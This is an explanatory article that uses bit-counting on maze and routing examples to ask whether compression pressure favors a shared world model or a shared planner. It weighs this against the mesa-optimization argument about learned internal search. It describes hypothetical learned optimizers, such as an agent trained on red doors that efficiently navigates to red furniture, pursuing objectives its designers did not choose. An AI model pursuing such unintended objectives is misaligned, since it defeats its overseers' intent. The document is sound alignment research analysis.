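# Does compression favor a shared world model more than a shared planner?

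## World models, planners, objectives and description length

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed, and any goal it has received, to an action. Most policies of current interest are neural networks, and one network often handles many tasks. Such a network can take fewer bits to write down than a collection of single-task policies, because it can store a part once and use it for several tasks. The shared part might be a world model, which is information that predicts the results of actions. It might also be a planner, which is a procedure that compares candidate actions by their predicted results and picks one.

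Whether compression favors a shared world model more than a shared planner matters to an argument in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes that pressure toward short descriptions favors systems that search internally for good actions, and that such systems may pursue objectives their designers did not choose. If compression mainly favors shared knowledge of how the world behaves, this argument is much weaker, because a policy can use that knowledge without searching.

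This section introduces its terms through the example of a robot that works in an office building with 100 rooms and has to reach whichever room someone names.

### The robot's problem in symbols

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) writes it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. For the robot, S is the set of rooms it can be in (the states) and A is the set of four directions it can move (the actions). The transition function p gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, which accounts for locked doors and slipping wheels. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The reward r(s, a) is the number given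 for taking action a in state s, say 1 for entering the named room and 0 for any other move.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected total of future rewards from a starting state, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

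The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates discounting with a robot that maximizes value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the robot prefers the shorter route.

A robot with many destinations needs the destination g as an input, so its policy becomes π(a | s, g). *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this multi-goal setting, where only the reward changes, from a multi-task setting, where the transition function changes too. Within one building, the doors stay in the same place whatever the destination, and much of what follows depends on the transition function being fixed in this way.

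### Four things a policy may contain

"World model" is a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This includes models that forecast video without being given the next action. A video model of this kind, trained on corridor footage, averages over whatever the people in the footage did and cannot predict what would happen after a left turn. It is more useful here to define a world model narrowly, as one that predicts what follows from the system's own actions. Such a model can hold one-step facts ("east from room 12 leads to room 13") or, like successor features, longer-run ones ("the usual route from here passes the kitchen within five moves").

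A planner uses such predictions when it chooses an action. The simplest planner, forward search, tries every action from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, down to some depth, and returns the first move of the best path. With four directions and a depth of ten, it must consider 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, move sequences for one decision. Most of these sequences revisit the same rooms, and more efficient methods skip the repeats. Forward search needs only a few lines of code, though it takes a long time to run. Many systems execute only the first move, observe the new state, and plan again.

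An amortized policy moves that work into training. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) uses "amortized" for methods that spread the computation of solving optimization problems across many related cases. Engineers could compute the best move toward the charging dock from each of the 100 rooms and store 100 arrows. From then on, the robot looks up an arrow and moves. Zhu describes another way to produce an amortized policy, in which a learned world model generates practice trajectories and reinforcement learning improves the policy on them. The finished policy then selects actions without further planning. Real systems can combine planning and amortization. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, runs a tree search guided by a network that proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning.

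The fourth component is a represented objective, an internal variable that stands for what the system steers toward and that changes where the system steers when it is changed. The robot has one if it heads for room 47 when a memory slot holds "47", and for room 12 when someone overwrites the slot with "12". The reward function r, by contrast, is part of the training setup, and the policy may contain no counterpart to it. For example, reward for reaching the dock may have shaped all 100 arrows in the table, but the table has no entry for "dock" that someone could edit.

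Each component can occur without some of the others, as five versions of the robot show.

| Robot | World model | Planner | Amortized policy | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored arrows toward the charging dock | no | no | yes | no |
| Turns toward stored coordinates and drives | no | no | no | yes |
| Stored patrol moves, plus a network that predicts the next camera image from each move | yes | no | yes | no |
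| Search routine that queries a simulator on the building's server | no (it sits outside) | yes | no | yes |
| Floor plan, search routine and a slot for the destination | yes | yes | no | yes |

*Reinforcement Learning* lists systems like the patrol robot, which predict the future only as an extra training signal and don't use the predictions to choose actions. The coordinate-follower is crude and will get stuck behind the first wall it meets. It is also closer to a planner than it looks, because if its rule compared all four moves by the distance remaining after each, it would be a planner with a depth of one.

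The independence is only partial, because a planner needs a source of predictions, although a world model can exist without a planner. A planner also needs a criterion for scoring its candidates, but that criterion can be spread across a network's weights, with no single variable to overwrite.

### Description length

The description length of a program or network is the number of bits needed to write it down. Suppose the robot stores its 100-room building as a table with a row for each room and an entry for each of four directions. Each entry names the next room in that direction. Seven bits are enough to name one of 100 rooms, so the 400 entries take 2,800 bits. If the rooms form a ten-by-ten grid with a door in every inner wall, the robot can store a much shorter description: moving east adds one to the room number, moving south adds ten, and the outer walls block movement.

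So the length depends on the code somebody picks. Kolmogorov complexity removes that choice by taking the shortest code there is. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is then the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

$$K_U(x) = \min \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows by counting that most strings have no short program. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one, and fewer than one string in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten bits. The grid building compresses because it has a pattern, while a building with doors placed by coin flips would hardly compress at all.

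The choice of U still matters, within limits. Anyone with a program for x in one language can turn it into a program in another by putting an interpreter in front. The interpreter has a fixed length whatever x is, so for any two standard reference languages U and V there is a constant b with

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le b \quad \text{for all } x$$

This is the invariance theorem, which is why people drop the subscript and write K(x). The constant b is negligible for long strings, but it may not be for short ones, because it can be arbitrarily large (*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, 2012). Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" (quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008).

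This constant can distort comparisons involving planners. A routine that finds the shortest path through the floor plan takes perhaps 200 characters of Python, or 1,600 bits at eight bits a character, but only a few dozen bits in a language with a built-in shortest-path command. The constant allows for gaps of that size, so a claim that a planner has a short description, or that it beats some compact table of arrows by 1,000 bits, may reflect the language more than the robot. The floor plan of an irregular building is less sensitive to the choice of language, because its description grows with the number of rooms and no general-purpose language has that building's layout built in.

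No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers instead use upper bounds on K(x), such as the size of a compressed file.

Programs that produce the same behavior can differ in length. *Behavior versus structure*, a web page on the theory of agents, uses sorting as an example. Quicksort and bubblesort return identical lists by different steps, and they have different lengths and running times. Likewise, 100 tables of arrows, one per destination, can produce exactly the same moves as a floor plan and a search routine. Anything that favors short descriptions can therefore favor one internal structure over another, even when no test of behavior in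 the building as it stands could distinguish them.

### One copy, used by every task

A component is shared across tasks when the policy stores one copy and every task uses it. The robot's trips to the kitchen and the library share a floor plan if both use the same 2,800 bits. If each trip has its own floor plan, the policy stores 5,600 bits. We can distinguish the two cases by marking a door as locked in one floor plan, which changes the routes to both rooms if the plan is shared. We can test for a shared planner in a similar way, by reducing the depth of one search routine and checking whether this worsens trips to both rooms.

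Complexity theory has an exact statement of what the second task costs. For two strings x and y, Bédard gives the chain rule

$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + O(1)$$

Here x* is the shortest program for x, K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x*, and O(1) is a term bounded by a constant. The rule holds in this form when programs mark their own ends, as those in real programming languages do. Let x be the controller for the kitchen and y the controller for the library. The library controller then adds to the total length only the information that the kitchen controller does not already supply. The controllers can be counted in either order, because K(x, y) and K(y, x) agree up to a constant. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, lists this as symmetry of information.

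If y equals x, the second copy adds almost nothing to the description length. The shortest program that describes a network therefore encodes the floor plan only once, even if the network stores it twice. A claim that sharing saves bits has to be about a less efficient code, such as the weights as the network stores them, or about policies that differ in more than the number of copies.

Tasks can also share a planner without sharing a world model. A world model can serve several tasks only to the extent that they obey the same dynamics. The robot's 100 destinations in one building meet this condition, so one floor plan covers them all. If the robot worked in ten unrelated buildings, it would need ten floor plans, though it could use the same search routine in each. Which component offers more to share therefore depends partly on what varies from task to task.

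### Internal search and the risk argument

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". When training produces a network that meets this definition, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The robot with a floor plan, a search routine and a destination slot qualifies. A floor plan alone does not, however accurate, because nothing in it compares or scores options. The stored arrows don't qualify either, nor does the coordinate-follower, which has an objective but no search.

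Under this definition, a system's behavior doesn't show whether it is an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any search; its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one.

Structure starts to matter when circumstances change, such as when builders close a corridor. The robot with a floor plan can find a detour after one edit to the plan, while the robot with stored arrows keeps driving up to the barrier until someone retrains it. That flexibility is useful as long as the objective is the right one. In an example from the 2019 paper, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and both fit its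 training equally well. If it learned to reach red things and can search for routes, then in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it will still navigate efficiently, but to the furniture instead of the doors.

This worry requires both search and an objective that stays the same from one situation to the next. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their ultimate concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. *Behavior versus structure* makes a stronger claim, that agent-like structure does imply agent-like behavior in general, but it illustrates the distinction without proving the implication.

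A robot that fits the assumption poorly is easy to build. It could search three moves ahead at every step, but score outcomes by brightness on the ground floor and by warmth upstairs. If the brightest spot downstairs is at the foot of the stairs and the warmest spot upstairs is at the top, the robot may stay around the landing, searching constantly. In an open hall, the coordinate-follower heads for the same point wherever it starts, without searching.

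## The argument that compression produces internal search

Hubinger and colleagues offer two arguments that ordinary training pressures lead to internal search. One is about the length of policies, and the other is about how the work of finding good actions is divided between training and runtime. The arguments need different assumptions, so either one can fail even if the other holds.

### A short procedure in place of a long policy

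A few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a policy for it can be short whether or not it contains search. But a good chess policy has to respond well to an enormous number of positions, so a list of its responses would be enormous too.

Training tends to favor simple policies, and Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons. Engineers may penalize large weights or make parts of a network share them. A network has a fixed size, so training has to fit as much performance as it can into limited capacity. Even without a penalty, networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their data than a complicated one. John Wentworth adds another mechanism in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). If a policy needs only some of a network's parameters, the others can take many values without changing what the network does. More of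 the possible networks then implement that policy, so training is more likely to find one of them.

A network can shorten a long policy by storing a search procedure that works out responses, instead of storing every response. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed form of the policy it carries out. It can also detect relevant features of its environment while it runs, so it needs to store less information about them. Search should shorten the policy most where details vary widely but one strategy works throughout, as tree search does in Go, chess and shogi. It would not shorten a classifier that has to learn random labels, because random labels have no pattern to exploit.

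Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a single task could be enough to produce internal search. In their example, a learned algorithm is given a maze and must output a path through it, and training uses only one maze. Suppose the solution is 10,000 moves long. Storing it takes two bits per move, or 20,000 bits, while a path-finding routine like the robot's takes perhaps 1,600 bits and would solve any other maze as well. If the pressure toward short programs is strong enough, training might produce the general maze-solver.

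Wentworth gives a reason to expect the search procedure to accept different goals. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks down into smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento. One routine that accepts any start and destination can plan both the whole trip and its parts, and it takes less code than a separate routine for each.

However, the maze example leaves out the space needed to store a map. The path-finder receives the maze as an input, whereas the office robot receives only a destination and has to store the floor plan. If the path-finder also had to store its maze, a plain map would need about two bits per cell to record the walls. A maze with a 10,000-move solution has more than 10,000 cells, so the map alone would take over 20,000 bits, and the stored solution would be the shorter policy.

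A short program can also solve some mazes without search. In a maze without loops, it can reach the end by always following the left wall. This rule never compares routes, and it is probably shorter than a path-finding algorithm.

The claim that training favors short descriptions is also disputed. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov argued that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favors networks whose squared weights have a small sum. Such a network need not have a short description. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that he had some mathematics hinting that favoring small weights is roughly equivalent to favoring short descriptions, and Vendrov agreed that this would be a crux. Vendrov still became more inclined to expect search, because Wentworth had persuaded him that there are general methods for generating the shortcuts that make search efficient.

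Hubinger and colleagues also point out that training may not reach a policy even if compression favors it. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps that each improve performance, and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. They think a penalty on running time would also work against search, since it would favor working out the answers in advance.

### Where the optimization happens

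Hubinger and colleagues' other argument for internal search does not involve description length. Finding good actions takes optimization, which they measure in bits, with each bit halving the remaining options. Training can do this optimization in advance by tuning the policy, or the policy can do it by searching when it runs. Optimization during training has to be spread over every situation the policy might meet, while a search at run time can focus on the current one.

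To model the trade-off, they suppose that an environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend. It costs f(x) of those bits to produce a policy that can supply x bits of its own at run time, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning. Each instance gets an equal share of the tuning plus all x bits of search. The best amount of search, x\*, is the value of x that makes the total largest:

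$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P$$

Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) = x², so each extra bit of search uses more of P than the one before. Raising x by one bit removes roughly 2x/N bits of tuning from each instance, which is worthwhile as long as 2x/N is below one. The best value of x is therefore N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where f(x) uses all of P.

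| Instances (N) | Best search (x\*) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search hardly matters with ten instances. With 1,000, tuning alone could supply only 10 bits per instance, so the best policy puts the whole budget into search. N/2 would be 500, but that much search would require 250,000 bits, which is more than the budget.

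The growth of x\* with N depends above all on the assumption that the instances share nothing. Suppose instead that a tenth of all tuning helps on every instance and only the other nine-tenths has to be divided among them. The total for each instance becomes

$$(P - f(x))\left(0.1 + \frac{0.9}{N}\right) + x$$

With 1,000 instances, x\* drops from 100 to about 5, and adding more instances never raises it above 5. The robot uses the same floor plan for all 100 destinations, so training that improves the floor plan improves every trip. The original formula thus assumes, among other things, that there is no shared world model.

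A related problem is that Hubinger and colleagues assume f(x) does not depend on N. They reason that an optimization algorithm looks much the same in any environment, although they accept that this cannot be completely true. But for an effective route-searcher, f(x) includes the work of learning the layout. Each unrelated building needs its own floor plan, so f(x) grows with the number of buildings unless the robot receives or discovers each plan when it arrives.

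Wentworth observes that the shortcuts that speed up a search tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, which also ties efficient search to a particular environment. For example, straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide for road trips between most pairs of cities but useless for moderating an online debate.

It is also unclear what counts as an instance. A robot that serves 100 rooms in each of ten buildings could have ten instances or 1,000. With the numbers above, x\* would be 5 for ten instances and 100 for 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this vagueness and suggest varying the environment at one level while holding the others fixed. They describe the formula as a toy model with questionable simplifications.

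### Whether agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure

Neither argument includes a test for search inside a network. The general question is whether a system that behaves like an agent, reliably bringing about certain outcomes in many circumstances, must also be built like one. Researchers in the theory of agents call this the agent structure problem. An enormous look-up table seems to be a counterexample, but producing the table may have required a search somewhere else, just as engineers had to compute the robot's 100 arrows before storing them.

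Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes the theorem that would settle the question in favor of internal structure. It would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely has an internal world model and an internal search process, with a probability that approaches one as the system grows or undergoes more optimization. Wentworth includes this limit mainly to make room for compression arguments. He would give "no credit" for a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

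Wentworth describes the search process as a subsystem with a narrow interface. It takes in a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan, and exchanges nothing else important with the rest of the system. The world model is another subsystem, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth doesn't specify what those queries would look like.

This definition doesn't require the search process to compare candidate plans. A set of 100 tables of arrows, one per destination, takes in a goal and returns a route, so it arguably qualifies even though it doesn't search. In a comment on Wentworth's earlier essay, Oliver Sourbut similarly objects that the definition seems to include inverting a matrix to solve a least-squares problem. A theorem about search in Wentworth's sense could therefore be true of systems that have no planner in the narrower sense.

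Conversely, a system might plan without separating modeling from planning. A commenter on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes an algorithm that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples several possible models of the world. It scores each model against the evidence and adjusts the plan slightly for each, giving more weight to those that score better. The algorithm should converge on the same plan as a system that first builds a world model and then searches, but it never stores a best model. It generally takes more computation, and the commenter suggests that the most efficient version might separate modeling from planning.

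### What a length limit selects for

Alex Altair's formalization of the problem, which inspired part of *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, gives description length an explicit role. Altair hypothesizes that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The procedure is to run every policy in some class in a range of environments and keep those that perform well. Look-up tables can pass this test, because a table can copy the behavior of any successful policy over a finite period. Altair therefore adds a limit on length:

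$$\{\, \pi : \mathrm{perf}(\pi, t) \ge r, \;\; \mathrm{len}(\pi) \le n \,\}$$

Here perf(π, t) is the policy's performance across the environments up to time t, r is the required performance, and n is the maximum length allowed. Altair expects the surviving policies to look more like agents as t and r rise and n falls. However, n cannot fall below the length of an actual agent, or it would exclude agents too. Altair has not yet defined a measure of how agent-like a structure is, so the proposal is not precise enough to prove or disprove.

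The limit does exclude look-up tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates the minimum length of a table that stores a code for every input and output. If these are all different, a table for k inputs needs at least 2k log₂(2k) bits, so a 1,600-bit program that answers 104 such inputs correctly cannot be a table. It could still be almost any other kind of program. One example, from the discussion below the post, takes the last digit of a number and looks up its square in a ten-row table. This program is short and works for every whole number, but it has no world model, planner or values.

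*Robust Finite Policies* rules out tables without imposing a length limit. It considers how fast a policy's successes accumulate as its environment grows. If they accumulate faster than those of every policy that always takes the same action, the policy cannot be a finite table with a default action for everything else. The proof treats policies as finite-state machines and shows that such a policy must contain at least two distinct loops associated with different actions. The paper leaves world models, search and values to future work.

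The environment determines which of Altair's three components remain under a length limit. In the ten-by-ten building with a door in every inner wall, the robot can reach any room by moving east or west to the right column and then north or south to the right row. This rule is very short and always produces a shortest route. It uses the destination, so it has something like a representation of values, but it has no floor plan or planner. In an irregular building, the rule fails, and any policy that serves all 100 destinations well must contain a lot of information about the layout.

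That information need not take the form of a separate world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an optimal policy for even one reward function carries n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. The proof assumes a deterministic policy and an observer who initially considers all transition probabilities equally likely. For 100 rooms and four directions, this is 200 bits, the same as the length of the table of 100 arrows. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the policy.

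A limit on stored information can force a policy to keep a model, as *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) proves under certain conditions. Suppose the robot inspects the doors in the morning, keeps only a summary of what it saw, and receives its errand in the afternoon, and the errands vary enough that every difference in its beliefs about the doors affects the best choice on some errand. If the robot always chooses optimally and its summary is as small as possible, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the possible states of the doors. The post compares this to the way a limit on information could force a network to become a mesa-optimizer. But the proof covers only the summary, and the robot could turn the summary and the errand into moves by search or by a stored rule.

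If an agent passes Altair's filter, so does any policy that performs as well and is no longer. Showing that the filter selects for planners would therefore require comparing search with other short policies, but Hubinger and colleagues compare it only with "simply memorizing the correct output for each input". A policy that stores a compact world model and converts it into actions without search can also be shorter than a table of memorized outputs, and their 2019 argument gives no reason to think that adding a planner would shorten it further.

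## How many bits each shared component saves

Hubinger and colleagues compare a policy that searches with a policy that memorizes. A multi-task policy could also have a separate planner for each task and one shared map, or a separate map for each task and one shared planner. Simple arithmetic shows which of these two designs takes fewer bits, and the answer depends on the size of the world.

Suppose the policy handles N goals, its world model takes m bits, and its planner takes c bits. Sharing the model removes N − 1 copies of it, which saves (N − 1)m bits. Sharing the planner saves (N − 1)c bits. Sharing the longer component therefore saves more whenever there is more than one goal.

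### Two mazes with 100 goals each

The mazes here are invented for illustration, and no study measured these totals. The first maze is a ten-by-ten grid with 180 pairs of neighboring cells. The model takes 180 bits, one for each pair, to record whether there is a wall between the two cells. The office robot's floor plan took 2,800 bits because it had to name the room behind every door, whereas a cell's position on a grid already determines which cells are next to it. Naming one of the 100 cells takes seven bits.

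The second maze is 1,000 cells on each side. It has 1,998,000 pairs of neighboring cells, and naming a cell takes 20 bits. The planner can be the same in both mazes, because a path-finding routine doesn't get longer as the map grows. We assume the planner takes 1,000 bits, which is between the 1,600 bits of the Python routine and the few dozen bits needed in a language with a built-in shortest-path command.

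| Arrangement | Length in bits | 10 × 10 maze | 1,000 × 1,000 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copies of both | N(m + c + g) | 118,700 | 199,902,000 |
| Shared model only | m + N(c + g) | 100,880 | 2,100,000 |
| Shared planner only | c + N(m + g) | 19,700 | 199,803,000 |
| Both shared | m + c + Ng | 1,880 | 2,001,000 |

Sharing the planner saves 99,000 bits in either maze. Sharing the model saves 17,820 bits in the small maze and 197,802,000 bits in the large one, about 2,000 times as much as sharing the planner. The planner and the model are about equally long in a maze of 23 by 23 cells.

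The result for the small maze could reverse in a language with a built-in shortest-path command, because the planner might then be shorter than the 180-bit map, and sharing the map would save more. The result for the large maze would change only if the planner took nearly two million bits.

However, the number of cells is only a stand-in for the amount of irregular detail. If every inner wall of the large maze had a door, a one-line rule would describe the whole maze, and the planner would again be the longer component. The large maze needs two million bits only if no shorter program could reproduce its walls.

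The tasks must also take place in the same maze. If each of the 100 goals were in a different large maze, the tasks could share only the planner, as with the robot in unrelated buildings. Sharing it would still save 99,000 bits, but that is about 0.05 percent of the total.

These totals assume a code that stores every copy in full, since the shortest program would store a repeated component only once. The differences in the table therefore matter for a neural network only to the extent that each extra copy uses weights that training would otherwise save or use for something else.

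### Sharing a planner and having one

All four arrangements contain at least one planner, so the table can't show whether a policy should have a planner at all. That requires a comparison with a policy that has none. The simplest such policy stores a table of arrows for each goal, with two bits per cell to pick one of four directions. For 100 goals, these tables take 20,000 bits in the small maze and 200 million bits in the large one.

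A shared model and planner take 1,880 bits in the small maze, so they save 18,120 bits, about 18 times the planner's length. In the large maze they save 197,999,000 bits, almost 200,000 times the planner's length. Having a planner can therefore save a great many bits even in a world where sharing it saves almost none.

The saving depends on both components, because the planner has to search the map to find the moves that the arrows would otherwise store. But if the small-maze policy already stores the map for some other purpose, adding a planner and a list of goals takes only 1,700 bits and makes all 20,000 bits of arrows unnecessary.

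With few goals, the tables can be shorter than the model and planner. In the small maze, each goal's table takes 200 bits, while the model and planner take 1,180 bits plus seven for each goal. The tables are therefore shorter for six goals (1,200 bits against 1,222) but longer for seven (1,400 against 1,229).

In the large maze, the planner saves only 980 bits out of two million when there is one goal. This small saving is an artifact of the coding, which uses two bits for each cell's arrow but slightly fewer than two per cell for the walls. Compression therefore barely favors a planner for a single task, even in a huge maze. The planner's large advantage begins with the second goal, which adds another two million bits if stored as a table but only 20 bits if stored as an entry in a list.

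### From a model to a policy in a fixed number of bits

The planner's length stays constant in much more general settings than mazes. Take any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and write its transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor as fractions. One fixed program can find an optimal policy for it by brute force:

1. List every policy that assigns one action to each state.
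2. Compute the value of each policy from every state, by solving a set of linear equations.
3. Return the first policy in the list that no other policy beats from any starting state.

A standard theorem guarantees that the list contains such a policy. For the small maze the list has 4¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10⁶⁰, which is hopeless for running time but irrelevant to length. The text of the program is the same for every process, so

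$$K(\pi^* \mid M, r) \le k$$

Here M is the transition function together with the discount factor, r is the reward function, and π\* is the policy the program returns. The constant k depends on the reference language but not on the number of states. Given M and r, the optimal policy contains almost no further information, even if writing it out would take 200 million bits.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proves a related bound for an agent that acts for t steps in a deterministic environment, possibly alongside other agents. The shortest optimal policy is at most K(t) plus a constant number of bits longer than the shortest description of the environment, including its rewards. The proof also uses brute force. A program that contains the description can simulate every sequence of actions up to step t and keep the sequences that earn the most reward. K(t)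 is the number of bits needed to specify t, so that the program stops at the right step. For a million steps, it is a few dozen bits at most.

The bound holds in only one direction, because a complicated environment can have a very simple optimal policy. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that produces an incompressible stream of observations and gives the highest reward for a simple response, such as repeating each observation. Describing this environment takes many bits, but the best policy just copies its input, so it needs neither a world model nor a planner.

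A policy that has a model can therefore always use a short planner, but the inequality doesn't imply that the shortest good policy does. Whether it does depends on how short the alternatives can be.

### Tables for related goals overlap

Storing the 100 tables for the large maze independently takes 200 million bits, but neighboring goals have very similar tables. In a maze without loops, the tables for two cells joined by a passage differ only at those two cells, because every other cell has the same first move toward both.

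A maze without loops also allows a much shorter policy that has no planner. The policy stores one table of arrows that lead to some cell A. When the goal is another cell B, it follows the arrows from B to A and reverses each one along the way. The other arrows are already correct, because from any cell off this path, the routes to A and B are the same until they reach the path.

For 100 goals in the large maze, this policy takes 2,002,000 bits plus the length of the reversal rule. The model and planner take almost the same number, 2,001,000 bits, even though the reversal rule never compares routes. In a maze without loops, every passage has exactly one arrow running through it, so the table of arrows is also a map. Compression still favors a single shared map, but it barely favors searching that map over applying the reversal rule.

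In a maze with loops, the reversal rule still reaches every goal, but some of its routes are longer than necessary. A policy that must always take the shortest route needs either a planner or more stored information.

*Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding* (Strasser, Botea and Harabor, 2015) measured how much stored information that takes on real maps. For each starting cell, the method lists the first move of a shortest path to every destination. It orders the destinations so that nearby cells tend to be close together in the list, then replaces each run of identical moves with a single entry. Runs are long because, from any one cell, the same first move usually works for a whole region of destinations.

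The largest map, from the computer game StarCraft, has 754,000 cells. For each starting cell, an average of about 260 runs replaced 754,000 separate entries. A variant that also removes repetition between neighboring lists reduced the whole database from 284 gigabytes to 576 megabytes, or from three million bits per destination to about 6,100. The policy still looks up every move without planning.

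Even a plain list of the map's 5.8 million connections, at 28 bits each, takes only about 20 megabytes, and a planner adds a negligible amount. For this map, the compressed tables are nearly 30 times as large as the map and planner together, and the uncompressed tables are 14,000 times as large.

The advantage can be smaller in networks with no spatial pattern. Buhrman, Hoepman and Vitányi's *Space-Efficient Routing Tables for Almost All Networks and the Incompressibility Method* studies the tables that tell each node of a communication network where to forward a message. A network with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so n(n − 1)/2 bits are enough to describe it, one for each possible link. If each node lists a neighbor for every destination, the shortest-path tables take up to n² log₂ n bits in total.

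Buhrman and colleagues prove that for almost all networks, about 3n² bits are enough for these tables and about n²/2 are necessary. The result assumes that nodes keep their original numbers and already know their own neighbors. For 1,000 nodes, describing the network takes about 500,000 bits. The tables take up to 10 million bits when written out, and between 500,000 and 3 million when compressed. A map with a planner is therefore at most about six times shorter than the best tables.

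The tables become much shorter still if routes may be longer than the shortest one but less than twice as long. The number of bits then grows at most in proportion to n log n. However, this count leaves out the neighbor lists, which together already describe the whole network. Also, in almost all of these networks, no two nodes are more than two links apart, which makes them very unlike mazes.

### Sharing behavior instead

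A policy can also take advantage of the overlap between tables by sharing pieces of behavior. The office robot's trips from the west wing to any room in the east wing could use the same arrows as far as the central hall, then switch to arrows for the particular room. In some research that applies description length to multi-task policies, the policies share behavior this way, without sharing a map or a planner.

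Thrun and Schwartz, in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, present SKILLS, an algorithm that looks for partial policies, or skills, useful in several related tasks. A skill saves bytes because the system describes its actions once instead of once per task. Sharing a skill can also lower performance, because the system must take the same actions in every task that uses it, even where the best actions differ. The algorithm weighs the bytes saved against the performance lost, and it found useful skills in simple grid navigation tasks.

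Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, start from a standard rule for choosing between explanations of data. The rule selects the hypothesis H that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D once H is known. An overly simple hypothesis leaves much of the data to describe separately, while an overly detailed one is long itself. In their method, the data are the actions that optimal policies take across many tasks. The hypothesis is a default policy that roughly predicts all of these actions. A separate control policy learns each task and incurs a penalty for departing from the default.

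One experiment uses a small grid world with four rooms. Goals appeared in only two of the rooms for the first 20,000 episodes, and in the other two for the next 20,000. The pressure toward simplicity made the default policy ignore the goal. It relied on the agent's position and last direction of movement, and typically headed for the nearest door. Agents with this default adapted to the new rooms faster than agents whose default was under no pressure to be simple. Agents also adapted quickly when the researchers hid the goal from the default policy by hand, which suggests that most of the benefit came from ignoring the goal.

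A default like this is useful for learning, but each additional goal still adds to the total number of bits. If the default takes b bits and each goal needs d bits of corrections, N goals take b + Nd bits. With a model and a planner, each new goal adds only g bits. In the large maze g is 20, and 20 bits is barely enough to identify one cell whose arrow should change. Moskovitz and colleagues consider only policies as hypotheses, so their experiment can't show whether compression would favor a shared default over a shared map or planner.

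### Predictions worked out in advance

The accounting so far treats the world model as a list of one-step facts, but a model can also store longer-run predictions. Suppose the policy for the small maze stores the shortest distance between every two cells. It can then move to whichever adjoining cell is closest to the goal, which requires a planner of depth one. There are 4,950 pairs of cells, and a distance of up to 99 takes seven bits, so the distances take 34,650 bits. That is more than both the 180-bit map they can be computed from and the 20,000 bits of arrows.

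The same thing happens on real roads. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares ways of finding travel times on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Storing the map and using a standard search algorithm to compute each travel time on request takes 0.4 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). Storing a complete table of travel times would take about 1.2 million GiB, three million times as much.

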